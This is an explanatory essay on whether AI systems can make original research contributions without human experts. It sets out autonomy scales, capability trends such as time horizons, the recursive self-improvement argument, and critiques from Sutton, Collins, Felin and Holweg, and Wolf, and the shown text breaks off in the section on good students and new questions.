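# Whether AI can innovate without human experts, and what capability trends imply

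## What innovation without human experts means

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now take part in scientific research, and in 2026 they helped settle several long-standing conjectures in mathematics. Most of these systems run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, then trained further to reason and follow instructions. People still usually choose the questions, guide the work and judge the answers. Researchers disagree about whether AI will take over these tasks too, partly because they use the same words to mean different things.

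Attempts to automate discovery are much older than language models. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces them to DENDRAL, a Stanford project of the 1960s and 1970s that inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. King and colleagues later built Adam, a robot that studied the genes of yeast. Adam selected experiments to decide between competing hypotheses, carried them out, and revised the probability of each hypothesis based on the results. King calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way. But people chose yeast genes as its subject and supplied the background biology it reasoned from. People who disagree about whether Adam made its discoveries alone may therefore disagree only about what "alone" means.

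### Original contributions

An original contribution is a correct result that is new to the field and that people who know the field judge worth having.

A correct result may not be new, or may not answer the intended question. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tested Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system for research mathematics, on conjectures by Paul Erdős. One of the "open" problems it solved, posed in 1980, was nearly identical to a question on a 2012 exam for Chinese high school students. Of 200 answers that the team could grade, 63 were correct under some reading of the question, but only 13 were correct under the reading the team thought was intended.

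The worth of a result is harder to judge. Feng and colleagues grade it on five levels, from negligible novelty to a landmark of generational importance, and insist that only experts in the particular area can assign the level. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that a computer-checked proof establishes a formal statement under its stated assumptions, while novelty and significance need separate evidence.

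This definition leaves the final judgment of a result's worth to people in the field, but it does not rule out innovation without experts. Specialists who assess a result after an AI system has put it forward have not contributed to it, just as a referee who assesses a finished paper has not helped to write it. Specialists do contribute when they read through a hundred outputs and pick out the good one.

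In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009) defines creativity as the ability to generate novel and valuable ideas. She distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A pupil who rediscovers an old theorem has been creative, but only an idea that is new in history can be an original contribution.

On Boden's account new ideas arise in three ways:

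- **Combination** joins familiar ideas that nobody had connected, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump.
- **Exploration** works within an accepted style of thinking, which Boden calls a conceptual space, and finds out what its rules allow. A chemist who identifies a new molecule of a known type is exploring.
- **Transformation** changes the rules. If all organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms, benzene cannot be a ring. Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that it is one, and so opened up the whole of aromatic chemistry.

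Innovation should include more than transformation. Boden thought that exploration makes up the vast majority of what even highly original scientists like Crick and Watson do, so counting only transformation would exclude most human research too. The boundary between exploration and transformation is also blurred, because any rule change, however trivial, permits something that was impossible before, and somebody has to judge whether the change was superficial.

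Boden argued that the difficulty for computers is evaluating ideas. A program can combine stored ideas endlessly, but in 2009 programs lacked the knowledge people use to tell an apt combination from a pointless one. Language models have since absorbed much of that knowledge, though how well they judge with it is still disputed. Boden's *Creativity in a Nutshell* makes a similar point about programs that evolve images by altering their own rules. Getting a program to transform its rules is fairly easy, but it is hard to state human taste clearly enough for the program to apply it, so a person picks the best images in each generation.

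### Where experts come in

"Without human experts" can mean that no specialist takes part in the research, or that no specialist's work went into the system's training. Today's leading language models don't meet the second condition, because they learned from textbooks, papers and code that specialists wrote, but they could still do research without a specialist taking part.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) describes two extremes of training. At one extreme, a system with access to all known mathematics has to go beyond it to discover anything. At the other, an imagined "MathZero" would start from the foundations alone and have to rediscover human mathematics. The name alludes to AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that was given only the rules of chess and Go and mastered them by playing against itself. Small systems of this kind exist, such as Minimo,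 which trains its language model only on mathematics it has generated.

Research is unaided if no human expert contributes at any stage after the system is trained, from choosing the question to judging the result. An AI's research can therefore count as unaided even if the AI learned from human books, just as a mathematician who learned from textbooks can prove a theorem alone. What the system was trained on still matters, because depending on it might limit what the system can discover.

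Expert input is anything a human specialist supplies, and it can enter at more points than the phrase "AI discovery" suggests. Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, divide research into formulating a problem, solving it, verifying the solution and explaining it, and they rate the part AI played in each. In all 24 entries of their survey of information theory, people had formulated the question. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) also credits training the model and digesting the results for other mathematicians. Adding these two stages and dividing the middle of the process more finely gives seven, each with a question for anyone who claims that an AI has discovered something.

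| Stage | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Training material | What did specialists write, label or grade for the system to learn from? |
| Choice of question | Who posed the question and decided that it was worth asking? |
| Method | Who supplied the approach, the data and the measure of success? |
| Steering | Who corrected errors along the way, or decided to drop one line of work for another? |
| Selection | How many outputs were there, and who picked this one? |
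| Checking | Who or what established that the result is correct and new? |
| Interpretation | Who worked out what the result means and why it matters? |

The method row is easy to overlook. King notes that a predictive system usually starts with a problem people have defined, training data people have selected and an external measure of success. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is an impressive scientific instrument of this kind, but prediction alone does not make a system autonomous.

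An invented example shows how to use the table. Suppose a company announces that its AI has discovered a cheap treatment for a fungus that attacks wheat. The system's training included the published literature on plant disease and several thousand answers graded by biologists. A plant pathologist asked it for a compound that would stop the fungus and supplied the standard laboratory test. After a day, the system proposed a family of compounds that the pathologist knew were poisonous to wheat, so the pathologist told it to look elsewhere. It then proposed forty candidates. The pathologist chose five to test, and one of them, a common food preservative, worked. The system drafted the paper. The pathologist added that the finding matters because the preservative acts on a stage of infection that existing fungicides miss.

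Every row of the table shows some expert input. The result may still be an original contribution, provided that nobody had reported the effect before, other laboratories can reproduce it and plant pathologists want it. The system did propose trying the preservative, so the announcement is accurate on that point, but the system did not make the discovery unaided. To do that, it would have had to pick out this fungus as a problem worth solving, find or devise the test, notice that its first proposal would kill the crop, choose among its own candidates, confirm that the winner worked and see what was special about it. A technician could follow the system's written instructions without spoiling a claim of unaided discovery, since that is labor and not expertise, but repairing a faulty procedure would spoil it.

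Some researchers already publish accounts of this kind. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, generated the ideas, the proofs and the code that checked them. The author chose the problems, decided when to abandon them, ran the computations, designed the checks and caught a substantial number of errors. *Extremal Chowla sets and their linear analogues* (2026) includes a table that breaks the work down into individual ideas, showing what the AI proposed, what the mathematician repaired and what the mathematician supplied independently.

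### A scale of autonomy

Such accounts are detailed but hard to compare, and several groups have proposed scales that sum up a whole system. *AUTORESEARCH AI* (2026), a survey of systems that automate research, uses five levels:

- **L0:** people do all the research, with at most ordinary digital tools.
- **L1:** people lead, and AI helps with limited jobs such as searching the literature or drafting.
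- **L2:** AI carries out substantial parts of the work, such as writing code and running analyses, while people verify the output and decide what to accept.
- **L3:** AI plans, executes, checks and revises across several stages, and people step in when something goes wrong or looks doubtful.
- **L4:** AI completes research routinely without people, including forming the problem and rejecting weak directions, although institutions may still audit it.

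A system's level depends on more than how much of the research process it covers. The AI Scientist, a program that goes from an idea through code and experiments to a finished manuscript, is at L2 because researchers still have to judge whether its output is valid and new. The survey found no mature example of L3. It treats L4, where unaided research belongs, as an upper bound that no system has reached.

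Other scales use similar terms but set weaker conditions. Feng and colleagues call a result "essentially autonomous" if AI generated its core mathematical content without essential human intervention, even when people posed the question. In their main example, a person asked Aletheia to calculate certain constants for one type of mathematical group and then for two more, and it solved all three. This result is notable, but it counts as aided under the definition above.

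A single level can also hide large differences in autonomy between tasks. *ZGCM-1* (2026), an account of building an open language model with AI help, rates autonomy task by task on its own scale. Agents handled experiments and deployment largely by themselves, within goals that people had set, but had far less autonomy in designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms.

### Agents, checkable tasks and measures of capability

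An **agent** is an AI model that runs in a loop, using tools such as code and search to pursue a task over many steps. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) contrasts agents with assistants, which respond to one request after another, though the boundary is getting hard to draw. A typical agent splits a goal into parts, runs a search or a program, inspects the results and changes its plan. In Aletheia, one component writes a solution, a second looks for flaws and a third revises it. The cycle repeats until the second approves the solution or the attempts run out, and quite often the system reports that it has found no solution.

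A **checkable task** is one whose success a program or a formal proof checker can confirm quickly and with little effort. A computer can run a candidate program, or check a proof line by line if someone has written it in a formal language such as Lean. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) observes that novelty and explanatory significance need deeper expert evaluation. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), the main difficulty is producing a candidate where an easy and exact check exists, and elsewhere it is finding out whether the candidate is correct, new and worth pursuing. Even with a formal check, someone must confirm that the formal statement says what the theorem was meant to say. Research is open-ended when it includes deciding what to ask, what evidence would answer it and when to stop.

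An AI's **time horizon** is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An AI with a time horizon of four hours at 50 percent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though the AI itself may need only minutes. To estimate a time horizon, researchers time people on a range of tasks, run the AI on the same tasks and find the task length at which its success rate falls to the stated level. Jedlička reports that the evidence of growth in time horizons is clearest in software engineering, and that some observers describe the growth as roughly exponential. Time horizons depend on the kind of task, so a long one in programming does not necessarily imply a long one in open-ended research.

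A **capability index** is one score that combines a model's results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. A single benchmark becomes less useful as models master it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions at the frontier of expert knowledge, leading models often scored below 10 percent in early 2025, but several had passed 40 percent by June 2026. An index can stay useful after models master its older benchmarks if it weights each benchmark by difficulty and adds harder ones. Its units are somewhat arbitrary, though, and a ten-point rise doesn't translate directly into specific new abilities. A capability trend is the path of a time horizon, an index or a similar measure over time, and forecasts of what AI will do next often start by extending one.

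### Three views

One view is that AI will eventually make original contributions unaided, because the abilities research requires will keep improving until no stage needs expert input. Another is that AI trained on human work can rearrange and extend that work but cannot originate anything, however capable it becomes. A third is that AI will contribute more and more to discovery but only alongside people, who will still frame the problems and judge the results. *Autonomous scientific discovery* (Guo, Di and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this third view.

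## The case that continuing progress leads to unaided innovation

The view that AI will eventually do research unaided starts from how AI has improved so far. Philosophical Multicore's *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026), a blog essay from August, argues that AI has kept gaining new skills. In 2021 AI could not do arithmetic reliably, and it wrote code only in short snippets that a person had to check. In mid-2025 it could help with mathematics homework but could not do original research. A year later it was settling century-old conjectures every week. Its most impressive abilities are now in fields where it was almost useless five years ago. Many people still expect AI only to get better at what it already does, such as writing code and assisting researchers. That forecast assumes AI will stop gaining new skills, which is a stronger claim than it appears.

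Philosophical Multicore therefore cautions against long projects that divide work between AI and people according to what AI does well now, because AI may learn to do the people's share before the project ends. In 2023, for example, some people worked hard to become "LLM whisperers", experts in phrasing requests to get the best results from a language model. Within a couple of years, models understood ordinary requests and the skill had lost most of its value. An arrangement in which specialists choose the problems and AI solves them could become outdated in the same way.

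The full argument needs one premise that the essay leaves unstated, the fourth in this list:

1. AI gains new skills as well as improving its old ones. "Just looking at the past few years, AI has rapidly acquired new skills."
2. It will go on gaining them, unless progress hits a natural wall or people stop it. "The simplest extrapolation of recent trends is that it will continue to do so."
3. AI speeds up its own improvement. "One of AI's best skills today is assisting with developing even better AI."
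4. The skills that AI will gain include judgment about what is worth studying.

Therefore AI will eventually carry out every stage of research without experts. The essay's own broader conclusion is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work people do: "Anything you can do, AGI can do better."

Philosophical Multicore claims only that nobody has good grounds for expecting AI to stop gaining skills, and makes no strong prediction about which ones it will gain or in what order. A footnote adds that almost all the AI proofs up to then were counterexamples, single cases that refute a conjecture. The record is also a list of successes, which gives a reason to expect surprises but can't show that AI will gain any particular skill it lacks.

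### Two ways to forecast a new ability

The second premise needs more support than a run of past surprises, and *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) offers some. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, contrasts two ways of predicting what AI will be able to do. One extrapolates from what AI can do now and how fast it has improved. The other reasons from first principles about how hard a task is: what resources the human brain uses to do it, how much training data exists, and how much it costs to tell a system in training whether it has succeeded.

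Erdil thinks the first method often predicts progress better on tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. It fails on tasks that AI can't yet do, because forecasters tend to imagine the future as a better version of the present. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne expected computers to do well where programmers could write rules for every contingency. Deep learning, in which a system learns from examples, proved them wrong. Other economists then described AI as a machine that makes cheap predictions, shortly before it began to write and draw. AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do included neither programming nor mathematics.

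For tasks beyond present AI, Erdil starts from the fact that the brain can do them. A neural network should be able to match any cognitive task the brain performs if it has four things:

- about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second while running, a common estimate for the brain;
- about 10²⁴ operations for training, since a person lives for roughly a billion seconds before the age of 30;
- as much data as a person takes in while learning;
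- a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, which Erdil puts at much less than 100 megabytes, a limit based on the size of the genome.

Developers already had the first three for most tasks in 2025, so the learning algorithm was what they lacked. Evolution found one, and Erdil takes 10⁴⁵ operations as an upper limit on the search. People had so far used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰. If that total grows a thousandfold by 2030, the search will cover three more tenfold steps. Counting from 10³⁰, there are fifteen such steps to 10⁴⁵, so if each is equally likely to be the one that succeeds, the chance of success by 2030 is 20 percent. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure should be well above 10 percent, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power. However, the equal odds reflect ignorance about which step will succeed,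 and a different assumption would give a different answer.

The two methods give different forecasts for research. Someone who extrapolated from AI's abilities in early 2025 would have expected better research assistants. A 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues treated a task's need for scientific skill as a reason to think language models would not automate it. Erdil draws the opposite conclusion. Evolution made people very efficient at seeing and moving, but probably not at reasoning about science, so machines have less of a human advantage to overcome there. Mathematics has since gone much as this argument would suggest. But Erdil's second method also considers how hard it is to get feedback, which counts against an early arrival of research judgment. Researchers may need years to learn whether a question was worth asking, whereas a computer can check a formal proof quickly.

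Informed people can also look at the same trend and disagree about where it leads. In FAI's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, compares the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 to the sea drawing back before a tsunami. Some people on the beach saw a warning, but most carried on as if nothing had changed. By 2026 most had left the beach, though many still believed they could ride out the wave from a high-rise. Hammond attributes this to "exponential blindness", the habit of underestimating a quantity that keeps doubling. As the title suggests, empiricists go by what AI has visibly done, and extrapolators by where the curve is heading.

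Hammond's example is AI's time horizon, which was doubling every five to seven months. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that the curve was about to level off, but on the day their paper appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that stayed on the doubling trend. This is strong evidence against a plateau in early 2026, though the curve could still flatten later. Hammond's use of a trend doesn't conflict with Erdil's warning about extrapolation, because Hammond extends a rate of improvement, while Erdil objects to assuming that AI will keep doing the same kinds of task.

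### Why Patel changed position

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, used to be a doubter. His June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, called continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience, a huge bottleneck. Early in 2026 he would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

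Patel cites AI companies' measurements of how much AI speeds up their own research, but gives more space to mathematics. In 2023 a leading model could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 leading models could barely solve any problems from a high school competition, and in 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026 models were solving Erdős problems that perhaps nobody had tried hard to solve. That autumn AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Two years earlier Patel had asked the head of Anthropic why models that knew so much could not connect ideas from different fields to make discoveries, which they now do in mathematics.

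In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, the philosopher Toby Ord grants that AI is starting to automate proof but sees "very little evidence" that it can ask powerful questions or open up profound new fields. Patel accepts this, but replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either.

Patel also thinks AI research needs such abilities less than mathematics does. Mathematicians value a conjecture mainly for the understanding it may lead to, so a long list of solved problems is worth less to them than a new idea like group theory. AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or a model smarter, and they can use a method without knowing why it works. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its inventors published it in 2017, but the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have found it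 two years sooner because its central mechanism was already familiar. If much of AI research consists of combining known ideas and testing them persistently, it suits the systems that have done well in mathematics.

In replying to Ord, Patel concedes that an AI that solved every problem people gave it would still depend on them to supply the problems. The case for unaided innovation therefore rests on what happens after AI takes over AI research.

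### The feedback argument

Researchers use the term recursive self-improvement for a process in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI in turn. It would begin once AI matched the best people at AI research. A company could then run very many copies, and their discoveries would go into the next model. That model would be better at many things besides AI research, because learning methods tend to be general. For example, the transformer's inventors wanted better translation, but it turned out to be good at generating images too. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects this process to produce as much progress in one year as there was between OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-6. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, likewise reasons that an AI able to take over AI research would soon produce one able to do all white-collar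 work.

If this is right, AI research done by AI would produce originality along with the other missing abilities, without a separate breakthrough. People could set the goals and measures throughout this process, because expert help in building an AI does not stop its later research from counting as unaided.

The argument doesn't depend on a date either. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) notes that claims about self-improvement and superintelligence combine a view about the direction of AI with a view about its speed and scale. The claim that AI will eventually innovate unaided depends only on the direction. Erdil, for example, separates the two. In a debate that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any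 human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

One objection is that somebody has to define what counts as better. Cindy Wu argues in a comment that most of the work of building AGI is turning a vague goal into a measure that a system can't exploit. Patel replies that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, and how fast an AI trained only on text written by 1700 could work out general relativity. The relativity test comes close to measuring originality, because it requires a conceptual leap whose correct result people already know. A high score would still not show that the system could recognize such a leap when nobody knew the answer.

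Other objections concern the loop of AI improving AI. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, says that each new model catches up with people in some areas, but areas where it has worse judgment or can't check its own work then slow the research. A researcher does not become a hundred times as productive by using a model that writes far more code than a person. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, raises the possibility that present methods have a limit well below the best learner a chip could run. Millions of tireless AI researchers might then approach that limit quickly and stop there.

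In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) expects models to become superhuman engineers within a few years. Lambert thinks experiments will get much easier, but doesn't expect this to make the models dramatically different in nature, and thinks good ideas will become more valuable relative to good execution. If Lambert is right, the loop needs good judgment about ideas before it can produce models that have it. Patel's argument then depends on AI research containing enough easy discoveries to keep the loop going until it produces such models. That is plausible for a while, since many improvements have come from combining known methods, but nobody knows how many such discoveries remain.

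### Whether judgment comes with the other skills

The premise that AI will learn what is worth studying has the least support. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested it on current systems in *IdeaTaste*. They define research taste as judgment about what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try. They had six language models produce more than 90,000 research proposals in four areas, and compared these with the work of human researchers in the same areas. The AI proposals reached about 26 percent of the human level in matching the literature that researchers in an area cite, and only 18 percent in matching their ideas.

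A low match could be a good sign, since original researchers also depart from what everyone else is doing. To test this, Zhong and colleagues asked experts to rate proposals without telling them which came from AI. The AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper were rated lowest, which suggests the agents had found weaker directions rather than neglected opportunities. Compared with papers from 2026, the AI proposals came closest in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. The papers may have had an advantage in expected success, because researchers can drop failed ideas before writing them up.

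In the study, the agents could take up the tasks and methods that a community works on, but they rarely arrived at the concrete approaches and plans it later pursued. They seem better at naming a promising area than at deciding what to do in it.

People who hold the optimistic view can reply that judgment can be learned like anything else. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes Scientific Judge, a model that learned from citation records to assess the potential impact of research. It improved with more data and larger models, and the improvement extended to papers from later years and fields outside its training. The gains also held when the researchers compared papers with similar authors, institutions, dates and topics, so the model was not simply favoring well-known authors. The researchers then used Scientific Judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose research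 ideas. Its proposals received higher ratings for potential impact than those of strong language models.

This is evidence that a machine can learn part of what experts mean by taste. It learned to predict what a research community will value, which is one part of the test for an original contribution. But a higher rating doesn't show that an idea would work, and *IdeaTaste* found the largest gap in expected success. Citations are also a poor guide to ideas that a field is slow to appreciate. In an interview with Grant Sanderson, who runs the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, Patel discussed how checking a conceptual breakthrough can take a century. A model trained on recent citations would have little to learn from in such cases.

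Optimists also reply that AI's poor judgment today resembles its poor arithmetic in 2021. In *A beginning for mathematics*, the mathematician Daniel Litt (2026) recalls that three years earlier AI could not reliably add two numbers. He finds it hard to imagine another year of such progress but expects it anyway. Litt assumes that AI will soon be robustly superhuman at most or all aspects of mathematics, which would include choosing problems. Several years of rising results support that expectation for mathematical problem-solving. For judgment, the scores in *IdeaTaste* come from a single study, so they show how far behind AI is but not how fast it is catching up.

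## The case that AI trained on human work cannot originate

Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Alan Turing replied in 1950 that machines often surprised him, because people don't immediately see everything that follows from their instructions. He added that nobody can be certain that a person's original work isn't just the growth of seeds planted by teaching. He also expected machines to learn, and compared a child's brain to a notebook with lots of blank sheets.

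Language models learn, and no programmer decides what they write, so Lovelace's remark doesn't apply to them directly. In modern versions of it, human training material takes the place of the programmer's orders, and the argument is that a system that learned everything from human work can only give human work back. Some of these arguments concern one way of training AI, and others concern language models in general or any machine outside human society.

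### Imitation without evaluation

Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its successful attempts. In *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a recorded speech from June 2026, he retells an old joke that he thinks describes generative AI exactly. In the joke, a reviewer calls a researcher's work both novel and good, but adds that the good parts aren't novel and the novel parts aren't good.

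The argument starts with supervised learning, in which a system is trained on many examples until its output resembles them. Output that follows the examples is good because the people who made them did good work. The system's choices are partly random, so it can also produce something new, but only by chance. It might still make discoveries if it could recognize and keep a lucky result, but supervised learning gives it no way to evaluate its output, so the novelty that "flickers into existence", in Sutton's words, is lost.

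Sutton describes discovery as a process with three steps: variation, evaluation and selective retention. Natural selection and the scientific method both work this way. The variation can be partly informed, since good scientists don't choose theories at random, but where the answer lies must be somewhat uncertain. The evaluation can come from a person, as when someone asks an AI for several pictures and keeps the best. It can also come from an explicit goal, such as checkmate or a finished proof, and Sutton thinks only such a goal will make AI fully autonomous.

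The weakest step is the claim that imitation can't produce anything both new and good. A model that has learned to add can correctly sum two long numbers that nobody has added before. It has learned a rule that applies beyond its examples, so neither copying nor luck explains the result. Sutton could answer that applying a known rule isn't discovery. The disagreement would then be about how far beyond their examples learned rules can apply, which the joke doesn't settle.

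Yoav Goldberg, who studies natural language processing, objects that Sutton defines language models too narrowly. Developers now train the leading models with reinforcement learning as well as imitation, and run them as agents that test their own work. Aletheia's cycle of writing, checking and revising proofs contains all three of Sutton's steps. Sutton grants much of this. In his speech, he lists Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and the Go program AlphaGo among the systems that have found things both novel and good, and he accepts that some language models are now more than imitators.

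Sutton's argument is about a training method. Refuting it would take a model that was trained only by imitation and still made discoveries more often than luck could explain, with no grader, no search and no person picking the best output. The proofs of 2026 don't refute it, because the systems that produced them could test their attempts. Sutton ends by urging researchers to share their goals with AI scientists and "automate creativity and discovery", so he isn't pessimistic about machines. But much research has no goal as explicit as checkmate, and if experts have to judge each result because nobody can state the goal, the system still depends on them.

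### Closed spaces and communities

Harry Collins, a sociologist who has studied physicists for decades, argues that a machine that takes no part in the scientific community can't make a genuine discovery. A better training method would not satisfy him. In September 2026, shortly after OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, he argued in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* that scientists meet problems nobody foresaw and have to invent, as a community, the language to describe them.

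Collins's historical example is BACON, a program that its supporters in the 1980s credited with rediscovering Kepler's laws of planetary motion. BACON received data that already fitted the laws and found the pattern in them. Kepler had to work out what to look for and what counted as a result, using raw observations that mixed signal with noise. In Collins's view, every later claim of machine discovery raises the same problem, because finding a pattern in data that everyone accepts is different from getting people to agree on what the data are.

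Collins thinks machines do well in closed spaces, where people have already fixed the rules or cleaned the data. Chess, Go, mathematical problem-solving and some natural science are closed in this sense. Collins calls molecular biology "hypernormal" because its researchers agree about the entities and relationships they study and mainly lack the time to explore them all. Machines can make discoveries there that people never could.

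*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes a kind of judgment that language models miss. Collins had sent a small group of gravitational wave physicists a physics professor's paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. One respondent called it "professionally done", but they all decided to ignore it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the style seemed wrong, and the journal's papers mostly cited one another. Physicists learn this kind of judgment as apprentices, largely through conversation in closed groups. Language models learn from what people write down, and much of the important discussion at the frontier is never published.

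This evidence shows how experts dismiss papers and bears only indirectly on who can have a new idea. An agent could also look up some of the information the physicists used, such as an author's record, though Collins and Thorne doubt that anyone could say how much self-citation is too much.

A stronger reply is that people could give models access to expert conversation. Collins and Thorne write that language models "cannot or do not currently access" expert talk, which are two very different claims. If models merely lack access, a research group could give an agent its messages and recordings of its meetings. Collins and Thorne count messages as part of the conversation only among people who already know each other face to face, so an agent might still miss something, but an experiment could test how much.

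Collins's argument covers any machine that hasn't become a member of an expert group, whatever its design. Collins locates intelligence in human groups rather than in brains, just as the English language belongs to a society rather than to any one speaker. The argument leaves open whether machines could join such groups in the future. Collins answers "Not yet" to the question of whether people can build machines that mimic human beings perfectly, and Collins and Thorne say their case can't rule out developments nobody can foresee.

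It is hard to say what would prove Collins and Thorne wrong, because success on a published puzzle can't count against them if they attribute every success to text the models have absorbed. In 2023 ChatGPT failed a trick version of the Monty Hall problem, a well-known puzzle about a game show, but about a year later language models were solving it. Collins and Thorne attributed this to what people had written about the puzzle in the meantime, or to corrections made by hand, rather than to better reasoning. They then invented another version, on which people and models gave very different answers, and predicted that models would soon catch up in the same way.

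The proofs of 2026 are a better test, because nobody had written the answers down, but Collins already accepts that machines can succeed in mathematics. The argument would be circular if a field counted as closed whenever a machine did well in it. Collins and Thorne avoid this by naming an open field in advance. They find it very hard to see how computers could contribute to subjects like the science of Covid lockdowns, where judgments depend on moral codes and social context. An AI would refute them if it introduced a new concept or standard of evidence in such a field and the specialists adopted it.

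### Beliefs that run ahead of the evidence

Other critics think the problem lies in learning from data at all. In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) imagine a language model in 1633, the year of Galileo's trial, trained on everything people had written up to then. Almost all the astronomy it learned from would place the Earth at the center, and Ptolemy's geometry would support this with accurate predictions. Felin and Holweg argue that the model would call Galileo deluded because it treats what is often repeated as true. They think it would be more likely to endorse Tycho Brahe's astrology, which was popular with educated readers.

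"Theory Is All You Need", by Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, argues that new knowledge depends on "data-belief asymmetry", which means believing more than the evidence yet supports and then looking for the missing evidence. Its main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no bird heavier than 50 pounds can fly, and concluded that people never would. Lord Kelvin agreed that heavier-than-air machines were impossible. After Samuel Langley's flying machine failed in 1903, the *New York Times* estimated that success would take one million to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew nine weeks after Langley's failure. They had divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, so they knew which experiments to run and which data mattered.

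Language models have now solved problems that mathematicians couldn't solve for decades. This undermines Felin and Holweg's earlier claim that a model can't solve new problems and only repeats the wording of reasoning it has seen. Predicting text also doesn't require a model to reproduce the majority view. To continue a page by Galileo well, it has to follow his argument, however many other pages contradict it.

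The flight example is also weaker than it looks. An inventor who gave flight a 1 percent chance could still have had good reason to build a glider, because success would be worth so much. An AI could likewise test unlikely ideas without believing them. Felin and Holweg acknowledge that they chose their example "opportunistically", as a case in which a belief that looked deluded turned out to be right. Many more such beliefs really are deluded, and conviction alone doesn't show which ones are right, which the Wrights established for flight through experiments.

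That leaves the Wrights' division of the problem. Felin and Holweg regard formulating a problem as a higher form of intelligence than solving one, and they see no sign of it in AI. They make this argument about language models but extend it to any system that fits its beliefs to its data. They concede in a footnote that future AI might reproduce the human abilities they describe. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, a 2026 editorial in *Strategy Science*, cites their work on the limits of AI's causal reasoning but describes a yes-or-no question as too simple for a technology that is changing so fast. An AI could counter Felin and Holweg's argument by proposing a causal theory that most experts reject and designing the experiment that proves it right. It would have to do so more often than someone who picked unlikely theories at random.

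*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) makes a similar argument about physics. It focuses on abduction, or inference that produces a new explanation, whereas deduction only applies a known rule to a case. It draws on Zahavy, who points out that Newtonian physics faced no decisive crisis when Einstein began work on general relativity. Einstein started from the equivalence principle, which says that gravity and acceleration have the same effects locally. Zahavy thinks compressing the existing data could never have produced that principle. He thinks language models lack the physical experience behind such an idea, and he proposes training AI on world models, simulated environments that respond to its actions. If that works, the obstacle is learning from text alone. Sutton thinks world models are not enough either, because they also learn by imitation. Zahavy's and Sutton's proposals may be compatible,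 since an AI could draw better ideas from experience and use evaluation to select among them.

### Good students and new questions

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, makes a related argument from personal experience in *The Einstein AI model*, a March 2025 essay. Wolf describes getting top grades all through school and then becoming a mediocre researcher. Wolf could predict what examiners would ask but found it hard to question what the textbooks said. Wolf argues that people wrongly imagine Einstein as an even better student, when what matters is asking questions nobody else has thought of or dared to ask. Copernicus contradicted nearly everything astronomers of the time had learned. Biologists knew CRISPR as part of the immune system of bacteria before Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes.

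On this account, developers are building excellent students, because they measure progress with hard questions that have known answers and train models to be agreeable. Wolf expected AI to produce a proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, but said in advance that this wouldn't count as originating. By his standard, move 37, AlphaGo's famous surprise in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, wouldn't count either, because the rules of Go already defined the problem, and the equivalent of Einstein's achievement would be to invent Go.

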